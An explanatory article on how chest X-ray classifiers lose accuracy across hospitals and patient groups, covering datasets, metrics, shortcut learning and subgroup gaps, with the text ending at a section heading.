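# Distribution shift in chest X-ray classifiers and the role of patient covariates in their performance gaps

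## What are chest X-ray classifiers, and what can change between training and use?

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest radiograph and returns a score for each item on a fixed list, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) or an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). Radiologists call these items findings. Not all of them are diseases, since several lists include support devices, meaning the tubes, lines and pacemakers visible in the image. Nearly all of these classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of old, labeled hospital images.

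*MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes chest radiography as the most common medical imaging study in the world and reports that Rwanda had 11 radiologists for its 12 million people in 2015. A program that sorted chest X-rays reliably would be useful there, but it would almost certainly have been trained on images from patients elsewhere.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. Many of these differences involve covariates, which are recorded facts about the patient or the image other than the finding itself, such as age, sex, race, insurance, the scanner and the direction of the X-ray beam. Covariates also define the groups that researchers compare. When a classifier misses more disease in women than in men, or in one hospital's patients than in another's, the difference is called a subgroup gap. The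 same gap can have several different causes, and telling them apart depends on which covariates were recorded and used.

### From pixels to a score

CheXNet, which a Stanford University team built in 2017, is a convenient example. It is simple, it became famous for a comparison with radiologists, and many later studies of subgroup gaps reuse its design.

The images that CheXNet learned from were processed twice before the network received them. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), who assembled the images, report in *ChestX-ray8* that a chest radiograph usually measures about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels. They shrank each one to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and rescaled its brightness with the default settings stored in the file. The CheXNet team then shrank the images to 224 by 224 and adjusted the pixel values to match ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs on which the network was first trained.

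The network is a DenseNet-121. Its 121 layers pass small filters over the image and are grouped into blocks, in which each layer takes in the outputs of all the earlier layers. Early filters respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger patterns. The network then averages each of its 1,024 final feature maps over the whole image, which leaves 1,024 numbers. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function converts this sum into a pneumonia score between 0 and 1. The version for 14 findings has 14 outputs instead of one, each with its own weights on the same 1,024 numbers.

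Training means adjusting all the weights so that the scores fit the labels. Pneumonia makes this awkward because it is rare. In ChestX-ray14, the enlarged version of the dataset, Wang's group counts 1,353 pneumonia images among 112,120, or 1.2%, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 98.8% of the time. The CheXNet team therefore used a weighted loss. For an image with label y (1 for pneumonia, 0 otherwise) and score p, the penalty is

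L = −w₊ · y · log(p) − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

where w₊ is the share of negative images and w₋ the share of positive ones. At the frequency in the full dataset, a missed pneumonia costs about 82 times as much as an equally confident mistake in the other direction.

These weights change what the score means. If the true chance of pneumonia for an image is π, the score that minimises the expected penalty is w₊π / (w₊π + w₋(1 − π)), which is 0.5 when π = 1.2%. A score of 0.5 from such a model therefore means that the image is about as suspicious as the average one, not that there is an even chance of pneumonia. Someone still has to choose the score above which to act.

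CheXNet is now outdated, and current systems often combine a large pretrained encoder, which turns images into features, with a small classifier. In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder called RAD-DINO on 838,000 medical images without labels or report text, using tasks such as filling in hidden patches of an image. They then froze the encoder and fitted only a linear classifier to its output. On seven findings in a Vietnamese dataset, this combination did better on average than six other encoders, several of which were trained on far more images. As in CheXNet, the final step is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it still requires labelled images from particular hospitals.

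### Where the images come from

Most published work on these classifiers draws on a few public datasets. Besides the two already mentioned, these include *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), with images from Stanford; *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019), with images from a hospital in Alicante; and *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020), with images from two hospitals in Hanoi.

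| Dataset and its makers | Hospital, years | Images (patients) | Source of labels | Covariates released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, Wang and colleagues | NIH Clinical Center, US, 1992–2015 | 112,120 (30,805) | Text-mining software, from reports | Age, sex, view |
| CheXpert, Irvin and colleagues | Stanford Hospital, US, 2002–2017 | 224,316 (65,240) | Rule-based software, from reports | Age, sex, view; later also race, insurance and others |
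| MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, US, 2011–2016 | 377,110 (65,379) | Usually the CheXpert software, from reports | View, age, sex; race and insurance through a linked database |
| PadChest, Bustos and colleagues | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | 160,868 (67,625) | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest | Birth year, sex, view, manufacturer, exposure |
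| VinDr-CXR, Nguyen and colleagues | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam, 2018–2020 | 18,000 | Radiologists, from the images | Age and sex where known |

VinDr-CXR is the only one of the five datasets in which doctors labeled every image by looking at it. The labels in the other four come from the written reports, mostly extracted by software, and this process introduces errors.

Race is available for two of the five datasets, both American, and in both cases getting it takes extra work. For MIMIC-CXR, researchers have to match patients to a separate hospital database, MIMIC-IV. When Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues did this for *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), they found race and insurance missing for around 100,000 images. The hospital had collected this information only for patients who went on to intensive care, so the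 images without it come from patients who went no further than the emergency department. Comparisons by race on this dataset therefore leave out a large group of patients, presumably the less sick ones.

The fullest release of such data for CheXpert came five years after the images. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) added race, ethnicity, insurance, body mass index and the need for an interpreter, along with up to 47 technical fields per image. The insurance field gives each patient's status as of February 2024, not at the time of the X-ray, so someone who had an X-ray at 50 in 2003 is listed with the insurance they had at 71.

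Even in datasets that record race, the groups are very unequal in size. In the samples used in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, White patients account for 78% of the CheXpert scans and 77% of the MIMIC-CXR scans, while Black patients account for 7% and 19%. Researchers cannot use PadChest or VinDr-CXR to study race.

### Thresholds and error rates

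A hospital needs a decision threshold to turn a score into a yes or no. A score at or above the threshold counts as positive. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 radiographs, of which 100 show a pleural effusion.

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
|---|---|---|
| Score at or above threshold | 80 | 90 |
| Score below threshold | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Prevalence is the share of images that have the finding, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the classifier marks positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of images without the finding that the classifier marks positive, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, so neither means much without the other.

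AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so a classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 would order 81,000 of them correctly. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it can miss differences in the scores themselves. If a model ranks women's images as well as men's but gives women lower scores throughout, the AUROC within each sex will be the same, but a shared threshold will miss more disease in women.

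Studies of subgroup gaps often also use the underdiagnosis rate, the share of images with disease that the model labels "no finding". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who made this measure prominent, call it the false positive rate of the "no finding" label. That is correct but confusing, because a false positive here is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy, rather than the usual healthy patient labeled sick.

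The CheXNet team used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It is twice the true positives, divided by twice the true positives plus all the errors. In the table, that is 160 / (160 + 90 + 20), or 0.59. If prevalence drops from 10% to 2% while sensitivity stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, 1,000 images produce 16 true positives, 4 misses and 98 false alarms. F1 falls to 0.24, and the share of positive results that are correct falls from 47% to 14%. The classifier still distinguishes the two kinds of image equally well, but its F1 score has changed because the score depends on the mix of patients.

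In the comparison that made CheXNet famous, the model's advantage over radiologists looks fairly modest. Four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 test images for pneumonia. There was no independent reference, such as a laboratory test, so the team scored each radiologist and the model by agreement with the other four sets of labels. CheXNet averaged an F1 of 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, which only just excludes zero, and one radiologist scored 0.442, slightly higher than the model. The low scores also show how little the radiologists agreed about what counts as pneumonia on these images.

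The CheXNet team reported two limits of its comparison between the model and radiologists. Both had only frontal images, although the team cited an estimate that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. Both also lacked the patient's history and earlier examinations, and radiologists perform worse without them. Radiologists do not normally work under these conditions. The test images also came from the same dataset as the training data, so the test did not show how the model would perform at another hospital.

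### Which part of the data changes

Write X for the image, Y for the finding and A for the covariates. Any dataset is a sample from a joint distribution of the three, and the rules of probability allow us to split it up like this:

P(X, Y, A) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(X | Y, A)

The first factor describes which patients appear in the data. The second gives how common the finding is among patients of a given kind, and the third gives what the image looks like for such a patient with or without the finding. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, proposed naming distribution shifts after the factor that changes. Their version also includes the patient's true anatomy as a hidden variable, but the simpler version is enough for most purposes here.

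In a population shift, the first factor changes. For example, the average age is 47 in ChestX-ray14 and 60 in CheXpert, according to *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report that patients over 80 account for 1% of the images in ChestX-ray14 and 16% in CheXpert. Castro and colleagues regard pure population shift as the benign case, in which a good predictor should still work, but only if the training data cover the kinds of patient the model will be used on. ChestX-ray14 covers people over 80 thinly, with about 1,100 images spread over 14 findings.

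A prevalence shift is a difference in how common the finding is. Pleural effusion appears in 12% of the images in ChestX-ray14, 40% of the studies in CheXpert's training set and 4% of the training images in VinDr-CXR. Even if effusions look the same everywhere, Bayes' rule implies that the same image should get different scores in hospitals with different prevalences. If an image's appearance is five times as likely with an effusion as without one, the chance of an effusion is about 41% at 12% prevalence and 77% at 40% prevalence.

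Such differences can come from the first factor as well as the second, P(Y | A). Imagine two hospitals where 10% of patients under 60 and 30% of older patients have an effusion. If a quarter of the first hospital's patients are over 60, its prevalence is 15%. If 60% of the second hospital's patients are, its prevalence is 22%, even though the hospitals differ only in their patients' ages. In *Apples-to-Apples*, Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much of the actual difference between ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert comes from age and sex alone, for five findings. Age probably doesn't explain all of it, since the NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital that admits patients only if they have an illness its doctors are studying.

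Acquisition shift is a change in how images are taken or processed, and the clearest example is the direction of the X-ray beam. In the standard standing image, the beam passes from back to front (the posteroanterior, or PA, view). For patients too ill to stand, staff bring a mobile machine to the bed and usually take the image from front to back (the anteroposterior, or AP, view). The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so in an AP image it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos and colleagues warn that a model with too few AP examples may report cardiomegaly when the heart only looks larger because of the projection. The mix of views varies widely between datasets. VinDr-CXR consists entirely of PA images, AP views make up about 12% of PadChest, and 60.5% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR are portable AP, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient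 Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

If nobody has recorded the view, this shift appears in the third factor, P(X | Y, A), as an unexplained difference between images. Including the view in A moves much of the shift into the first factor, where anyone can measure it by counting the images taken in each view. The third factor can also change because the disease takes a different form in the body, which *RadEdit* (2023), following Castro's scheme, treats separately as manifestation shift. For example, a hospital's patients might arrive late, with larger effusions, and changing the scanner would not remove that difference.

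Describing a labelling shift requires a further factor, because the recorded label, L, is not the finding itself. This factor, P(L | X, Y, A), describes the labelling process and can differ between datasets even when everything else is equal. Irvin and colleagues ran their own labelling software and the kind that had labelled the NIH images on the same 1,000 reports from Stanford. Their software reached an F1 of 0.909 at recognising statements that the heart is not enlarged, while the NIH method scored 0.000.

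The treatment of uncertain and unmentioned findings has an even larger effect. The CheXpert software labels a finding as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, and researchers have to decide how to count the last two. By the counts in Chambon and colleagues, pneumonia is positive in 2.7% of CheXpert Plus images if everything else counts as negative, and in 11% if uncertain mentions count as positive. If researchers drop both the uncertain and the unmentioned cases, as some studies do, pneumonia is positive in 68% of the remaining images, because radiologists seldom write that there is no pneumonia. These differences come from how researchers treat the labels, not from any change in the patients' health.

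In the general literature, "covariate shift" means that the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the chance of the finding given the image, stays the same, as in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). The covariate here is the image, not the patient's age or sex. The assumption that P(Y | X) stays fixed is strong, and a change in prevalence alone violates it in the effusion example above.

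These shifts occur together when a model moves between real hospitals. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* moves a model from CheXpert to ChestX-ray14 and describes the change as a demographic and acquisition shift, with labels that were also defined separately. Prevalence changes too. A drop in accuracy after such a move is not enough on its own to identify which factor was responsible.

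### Where covariates drop out

People often say that a classifier "ignores" age or race, which can refer to any of three independent decisions that different people make at different times.

The earliest source of shift is the choice of training data. An automatic filter removed children, side views and poor images from VinDr-CXR, which left a clean dataset but no AP views to learn from. PadChest includes several views, but far more images of some than of others. More subtly, selection can create associations that do not hold in the wider population, and a model will learn these as readily as real ones. Castro and colleagues point out that this can happen between the image and the finding if both influence which cases enter a dataset.

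CheXNet and the models of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took only pixels as input. The radiologists who wrote the reports had more information. At the Boston hospital, they could consult earlier images and a short text on the patient's condition and the reason for the examination. Some of that knowledge went into the reports and from there into the labels, so a pixels-only model has to reproduce judgements that rested partly on facts it never receives. This problem is worst for pneumonia, because its diagnosis depends on symptoms and laboratory tests as well as the image. Bustos and colleagues advised users of PadChest to try models that also take in the projection, the manufacturer and other context.

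A model can still encode a covariate that is left out of its input. Pérez-García and colleagues could predict patients' sex and age from RAD-DINO's features, although the encoder had learned only from images. The chest looks different at 20 and at 80, and a network that detects fine detail will also detect those differences.

The last decision is how to evaluate the classifier. A single AUROC for a whole test set doesn't show how performance varies with any covariate, yet Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed that reporting only this was still standard practice in 2021. Splitting the results by race or sex is better, but it accounts for only one covariate. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are on average two to five years younger than White and Asian patients, and 60% of them are women, compared with 43% of White patients. In CheXpert, the age difference is five to eight years. Comparing results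 by race on these datasets therefore also partly compares them by age, and in MIMIC-CXR quite strongly by sex.

A covariate that differs between groups and also affects performance is a confounder, and it can produce a performance gap on its own. Suppose a model detects 70% of effusions in patients under 60 and 85% in older patients, regardless of race. If 60% of the effusion patients in one racial group are under 60, the model's sensitivity for that group is 76%. If only 40% are under 60 in another group, it is 79%. Comparing the groups by race alone would show a gap of three percentage points, which would disappear within each age band. The model would still miss more effusions in the first group, but adding more training images from that group would be the wrong fix unless the images came from its younger patients.

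## How much accuracy is lost at another hospital?

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet a year after it appeared and tested it externally, on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether such radiology networks still worked on images from other hospitals.

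### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The team combined the NIH's ChestX-ray14 images with 42,396 radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Patients averaged 63 years old at Mount Sinai, 47 at the NIH and 50 in Indiana. The share of images labeled with pneumonia differed more, at 34.2% for Mount Sinai, 1.2% for the NIH and 1.0% for Indiana.

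| Trained on | AUROC at the NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH model's AUC fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model's fell by 0.085 at the NIH. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana than at its original hospital, but this is weak evidence that the models work as well there, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. The 95% interval for the NIH model's AUC in Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the loss there could have been larger than either of the other two.

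The models' scores transferred to the other hospital much worse than their ranking of images did. If a model's scores are well calibrated, the actual frequency of pneumonia rises in step with the score, and the calibration slope is 1. The slope was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai model scored NIH images and 10.4 when the NIH model scored Mount Sinai images.

### Why pooling two hospitals rewards recognising them

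The model trained on both hospitals fell from 0.931 on the pooled test images to 0.815 in Indiana, which seems to be the largest loss. The 0.931 is the unusual figure, though, because the same model scored below 0.815 on the Mount Sinai images alone and on the NIH images alone.

Pooling images from two hospitals can raise AUROC because of the way it counts pairs, each made up of one image with pneumonia and one without. If we apply each hospital's overall prevalence to the 30,450 pooled test images, about 92% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others come from the NIH. A program that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient the same high score and every NIH patient the same low one would order 73% of pairs correctly, because in those pairs the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. In another 25%, both images come from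 the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The program gets the remaining 2% wrong, so its AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this check on the actual test images and got 0.861.

The trained network's AUC was 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals, so it could reach 0.931 overall only by scoring the Mount Sinai image higher in almost every pair of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it.

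Training on the pooled data pushes a network to use the hospital as a clue. The odds of pneumonia are about 0.52 for a Mount Sinai image and 0.012 for an NIH image, a ratio of roughly 43. If pneumonia looks the same in both places, Bayes' rule implies that the best prediction gives a Mount Sinai image about 43 times the odds of an identical-looking NIH image. A network that makes this adjustment has a lower training loss than one that doesn't, because the hospital does predict pneumonia in the pooled dataset. The adjustment causes errors in Indiana, where features resembling Mount Sinai's images have no such connection with the disease.

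All this requires the network to recognise the hospital, which turned out to be easy. A network trained to identify the source hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the field of view to show left or right, but removing the markers would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When the team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

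Building a model for a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Another network identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

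Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to isolate the effect of prevalence. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / at the NIH | AUROC on both pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
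| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal across the hospitals, the model lost almost no accuracy on the external test. As the difference in prevalence grew, the model scored higher on pooled images and lower on images from Indiana. The rise on pooled images is well supported, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because the interval for the most unequal group (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819).

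The inflated figure would mislead a clinic most about the number of false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the jointly trained model had a false positive rate of 29% on the pooled images, but 55% on Mount Sinai's images alone and 77% on the NIH's. The rate on Indiana's images was also 77%, at a slightly higher sensitivity.

### COVID-19 models and the complete version of the problem

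Pneumonia was about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH. The imbalance was total in many of the datasets used to train early COVID-19 classifiers, where all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the others from another. Joseph Janizek, who studied these models at the University of Washington, calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the university's Allen School (2021). Any systematic difference between the two sources, however trivial, then predicts the disease perfectly.

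In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks similarly to published COVID-19 detectors. Their first dataset took its COVID-19 cases from a public collection of 408 radiographs, mostly cropped from figures in scientific articles, and its negative cases from ChestX-ray14. The second dataset was meant to be fairer. Its positive cases came from a regional COVID-19 collection in Spain, and its negative cases came from PadChest, which covers the same region.

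In the 2020 preprint of the study, DeGrave and colleagues report that the model trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish ones. The AUROC of the model trained on the Spanish data fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when it was tested on the first dataset. Since chance is 0.5, the first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about three fifths. Training on the Spanish data, supposedly the fairer dataset, did not prevent the drop. Its COVID-19 and negative images still came from different years and different sets of hospitals, and AP views made up 58% of the COVID-19 images but only 5% of the negatives.

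The two datasets define COVID-19 differently. Images from journal figures probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. To test whether this explained the gap, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, as it did when they used much simpler networks.

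They then swapped the left-right markers between one COVID-19 image and one negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%, although the lungs were unchanged. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This is good evidence that the marker influenced the output, at least for that pair.

The study also found that some shortcuts work at other hospitals. Networks could predict the patient's sex and the X-ray view with an AUROC of at least 0.949 even on the outside dataset. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can use sex to improve its score on an external test without being better at detecting the disease. Even the 0.76 may therefore overstate the model's diagnostic skill.

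These failures partly reflect how hastily people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports finding differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Such models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

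### Four public datasets, seven networks

COVID-19 was an extreme case. For more ordinary findings, Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four datasets and tested each trained network on all four datasets. They used only PA images, to remove differences in view. The six labels were pneumonia, pleural effusion, cardiomegaly, lung cancer, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and "no finding". The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the seven networks, averaged over the six labels.

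| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50–0.58 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.72–0.90 |
| PadChest | 0.53–0.65 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.92–0.94 |

Many of these losses are several times larger than those in Zech's study, and some are hard to believe. Models trained on MIMIC-CXR performed close to chance on CheXpert, although both datasets come from large American hospitals, the same software produced their labels, and an effusion looks similar in Boston and at Stanford. Some of the drop may come from how these particular models handled the images, so the table may overstate the usual loss at a new hospital.

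The loss also varies between networks. ResNet101 and ResNeXt101, both trained on MIMIC-CXR, scored almost the same on that dataset (0.872 and 0.875). On PadChest, ResNet101 scored 0.860 and ResNeXt101 scored 0.485, slightly worse than chance. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the choice of network, and no network was reliably best. But each network was trained only once on each dataset, so we can't tell whether a gap like this comes from the network's design or from luck. Performance doesn't always drop on an external dataset. ResNet101 trained on CheXpert did better on PadChest (0.880) than on CheXpert itself (0.816).

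The other measures fell further. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how many of a model's positive results are correct as the threshold changes. For models trained on PadChest, it fell from between 0.72 and 0.82 on PadChest to about 0.2 on CheXpert. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of images with the label. That share averages about 0.17 across the six labels in both datasets, so these models did little better than guessing on CheXpert.

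The worst failures came from fixed thresholds. Rafferty and Rajan chose each threshold on the training hospital's data and kept it unchanged elsewhere, as a hospital might when installing a finished product. A ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average sensitivity of 81% and a false positive rate of about 25% on data from the training hospital. On MIMIC-CXR, both rates were 99.9%, so it marked practically every image positive for every label. Its AUROC there was 0.664, so it retained some ability to rank images, but the fixed thresholds made that ability useless.

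As in Zech's study, a network could also identify where the images came from. It was correct for all the test images from MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, 99.9% of those from PadChest and 90% of those from CheXpert. It cannot have relied on the view, since all the images were PA.

### Simulating a new scanner or a different patient

Networks that appear equally accurate at the hospital where they were trained can differ widely at others, so it would help to predict the drop in performance before installing one. The usual stress test changes an image's brightness, contrast or sharpness and measures how much performance falls. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific test, generating the image that a different scanner would have produced of the same patient.

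The researchers trained a generative model on PadChest images, together with the scanner and the patient's recorded sex. From each image, the model first infers hidden numbers meant to describe the patient's anatomy. The researchers then change one recorded fact, such as the scanner's manufacturer from Philips to IDC, and the model rebuilds the image from the same hidden numbers. They run a pneumonia classifier on the altered images and use the change in its performance as their prediction.

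To check the predictions, they trained classifiers on images from one manufacturer or one sex and tested them on real images from the other. They matched the real test groups to the original ones by age group and by the share of patients with pneumonia, so neither could cause the change in performance. They measured performance using average precision, which is closely related to AUPRC.

| What changed | Average error of the prediction | Direction predicted correctly | Correlation with the real change | Same, for the best simple edit |
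|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.017–0.032 | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Sex | 0.011–0.013 | 83% | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Scanner and sex | 0.003–0.032 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Changing the scanner had a clear effect on performance. Classifiers trained on IDC images got worse on Philips images, while those trained on Philips images improved on IDC images. Switching to patients of the other sex had smaller and less regular effects. Performance fell when classifiers trained on women were applied to men, but none of the tests consistently tracked the real changes in the other direction. The prediction errors for sex were smaller partly because there was less change to predict.

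The correlation of 0.93 for scanners overstates how well the simulation predicted the changes in performance. Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two lists agree in order, was only 0.49. If all nine classifiers improved on one scanner and got worse on the other, predicting those two directions correctly and guessing the order within each would already give a τ of about 0.53. The simulation predicted which scanner change would reduce performance, but apparently not which classifier would decline most. For combined changes, τ was a more encouraging 0.83.

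The method also needs images from the new scanner to train the generator, but those images don't need diagnoses. All the chest X-rays came from one Spanish hospital. Sex was the only patient characteristic tested, so we can't assume that age or race would also have a smaller effect.

### What a drop in performance leaves unexplained

Zech's Mount Sinai model lost 0.085 at the NIH, where the patients, images and labels were all different. The NIH patients were 16 years younger on average. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas the NIH probably had many outpatients. Zech's software also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so some of the large difference in prevalence comes from labelling.

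Differences in patients alone could cause a sizeable drop. Within CheXpert, Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet161 had an AUROC of 0.88 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.60 for those under 40. Using that model at a hospital with many young adults would probably lower its AUROC even if the scanners and labels were identical. Rafferty and Rajan attribute the weaker results to the scarcity of some groups in the training data. This explanation is consistent with the result for the youngest patients, but in PadChest the AUROC was lower for women than for men (0.913 against 0.958), although women made up 53% of the sample. It was also lower for people over 65 than for the middle-aged (0.824 against 0.966), although people over 65 made up 63% of the sample.

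Label errors make external results even harder to interpret. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, two radiologists reviewed 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 per label, and agreed with the dataset's label only 49% to 59% of the time. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one agreed in 35% of cases and the other in 15%. The written report supported a radiologist's correction in 64 of the 70 disputed CheXpert images, so the labelling software had often extracted the wrong label from the text. A model that has learned one hospital's labelling errors will score lower at a hospital with different errors, even when it classifies the image correctly.

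A comparable drop can also happen within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution and overlapping time periods. The classifier's AUROC was 0.76 on one set and 0.67 on the other.

Different causes of accuracy loss need different fixes. If the finding is rarer at the new hospital, a new decision threshold may be enough. A new threshold won't help a model that relies on the style of the metal marker in the X-ray image. If the new hospital's labels are wrong, the model may not need fixing.

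## For which patients do the models make more mistakes?

A classifier can make more mistakes for some patients than for others, even at the hospital that supplied its training images. In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for such gaps by sex, age, race and insurance. They knew of no earlier work that had checked chest X-ray classifiers for gaps by age, race or insurance.

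### Missed findings in three American datasets

The team trained networks with CheXNet's architecture on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and another on all three combined. For each finding, they calculated the model's sensitivity in every patient group and took the difference between the highest and lowest. The table gives the average difference across findings, in percentage points. Only MIMIC-CXR had race and insurance data at the time.

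| Covariate | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 7.2 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 4.5 |
| Age | 24.5 | 27.0 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Race | 22.6 | – | – | – |
| Insurance | 10.0 | – | – | – |

In MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity was lower for women than for men on 10 of 13 findings. Sensitivity for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, was below that of the median insurance group on 10 findings, and sensitivity for Hispanic patients was below that of the median racial group on 9. The largest race gap was 44 points, for pneumonia.

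Age had the largest average performance gap in every dataset, but the age groups with the worst results differed between datasets. In MIMIC-CXR, the models most often did well on patients aged 60 to 80 and badly on those under 40. In ChestX-ray14, they most often did badly on patients aged 60 to 80 and well on those aged 20 to 40.

Some of the extreme values probably come from very small groups. The age gap for emphysema in ChestX-ray14 was 100 points, so the model detected every case in one age group and none in another. Patients over 80 make up 1% of that dataset, or about 64 of the 6,373 test images, and few of those would show emphysema.

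Comparing the table's rows with each other is also risky. The race figure is the gap between the best and worst of six groups. Even if race made no difference and every group's sensitivity had the same amount of random error, that gap would be about 2.2 times the gap between two groups. The sex figures may be too large for a different reason. The paper defines each sex's disparity as its own sensitivity minus the other's, then takes the gap between the two disparities. If the calculation followed this definition literally, it counted the difference between the sexes twice.

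The model trained on all three datasets had the smallest gaps, which the researchers took as a sign that more varied training data could help narrow them. But they could score this model only on the eight labels that the datasets share, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of labels.

The study also tested whether models do worse for groups that supply few of the patients with a finding. Only 6 of 33 correlations were statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against the idea, because most of the correlations were in the expected direction. The bar for significance was also high. Each correlation used at most 14 labels and, after a strict correction for multiple tests, had to reach about 0.76.

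### Sick patients whom the model labels healthy

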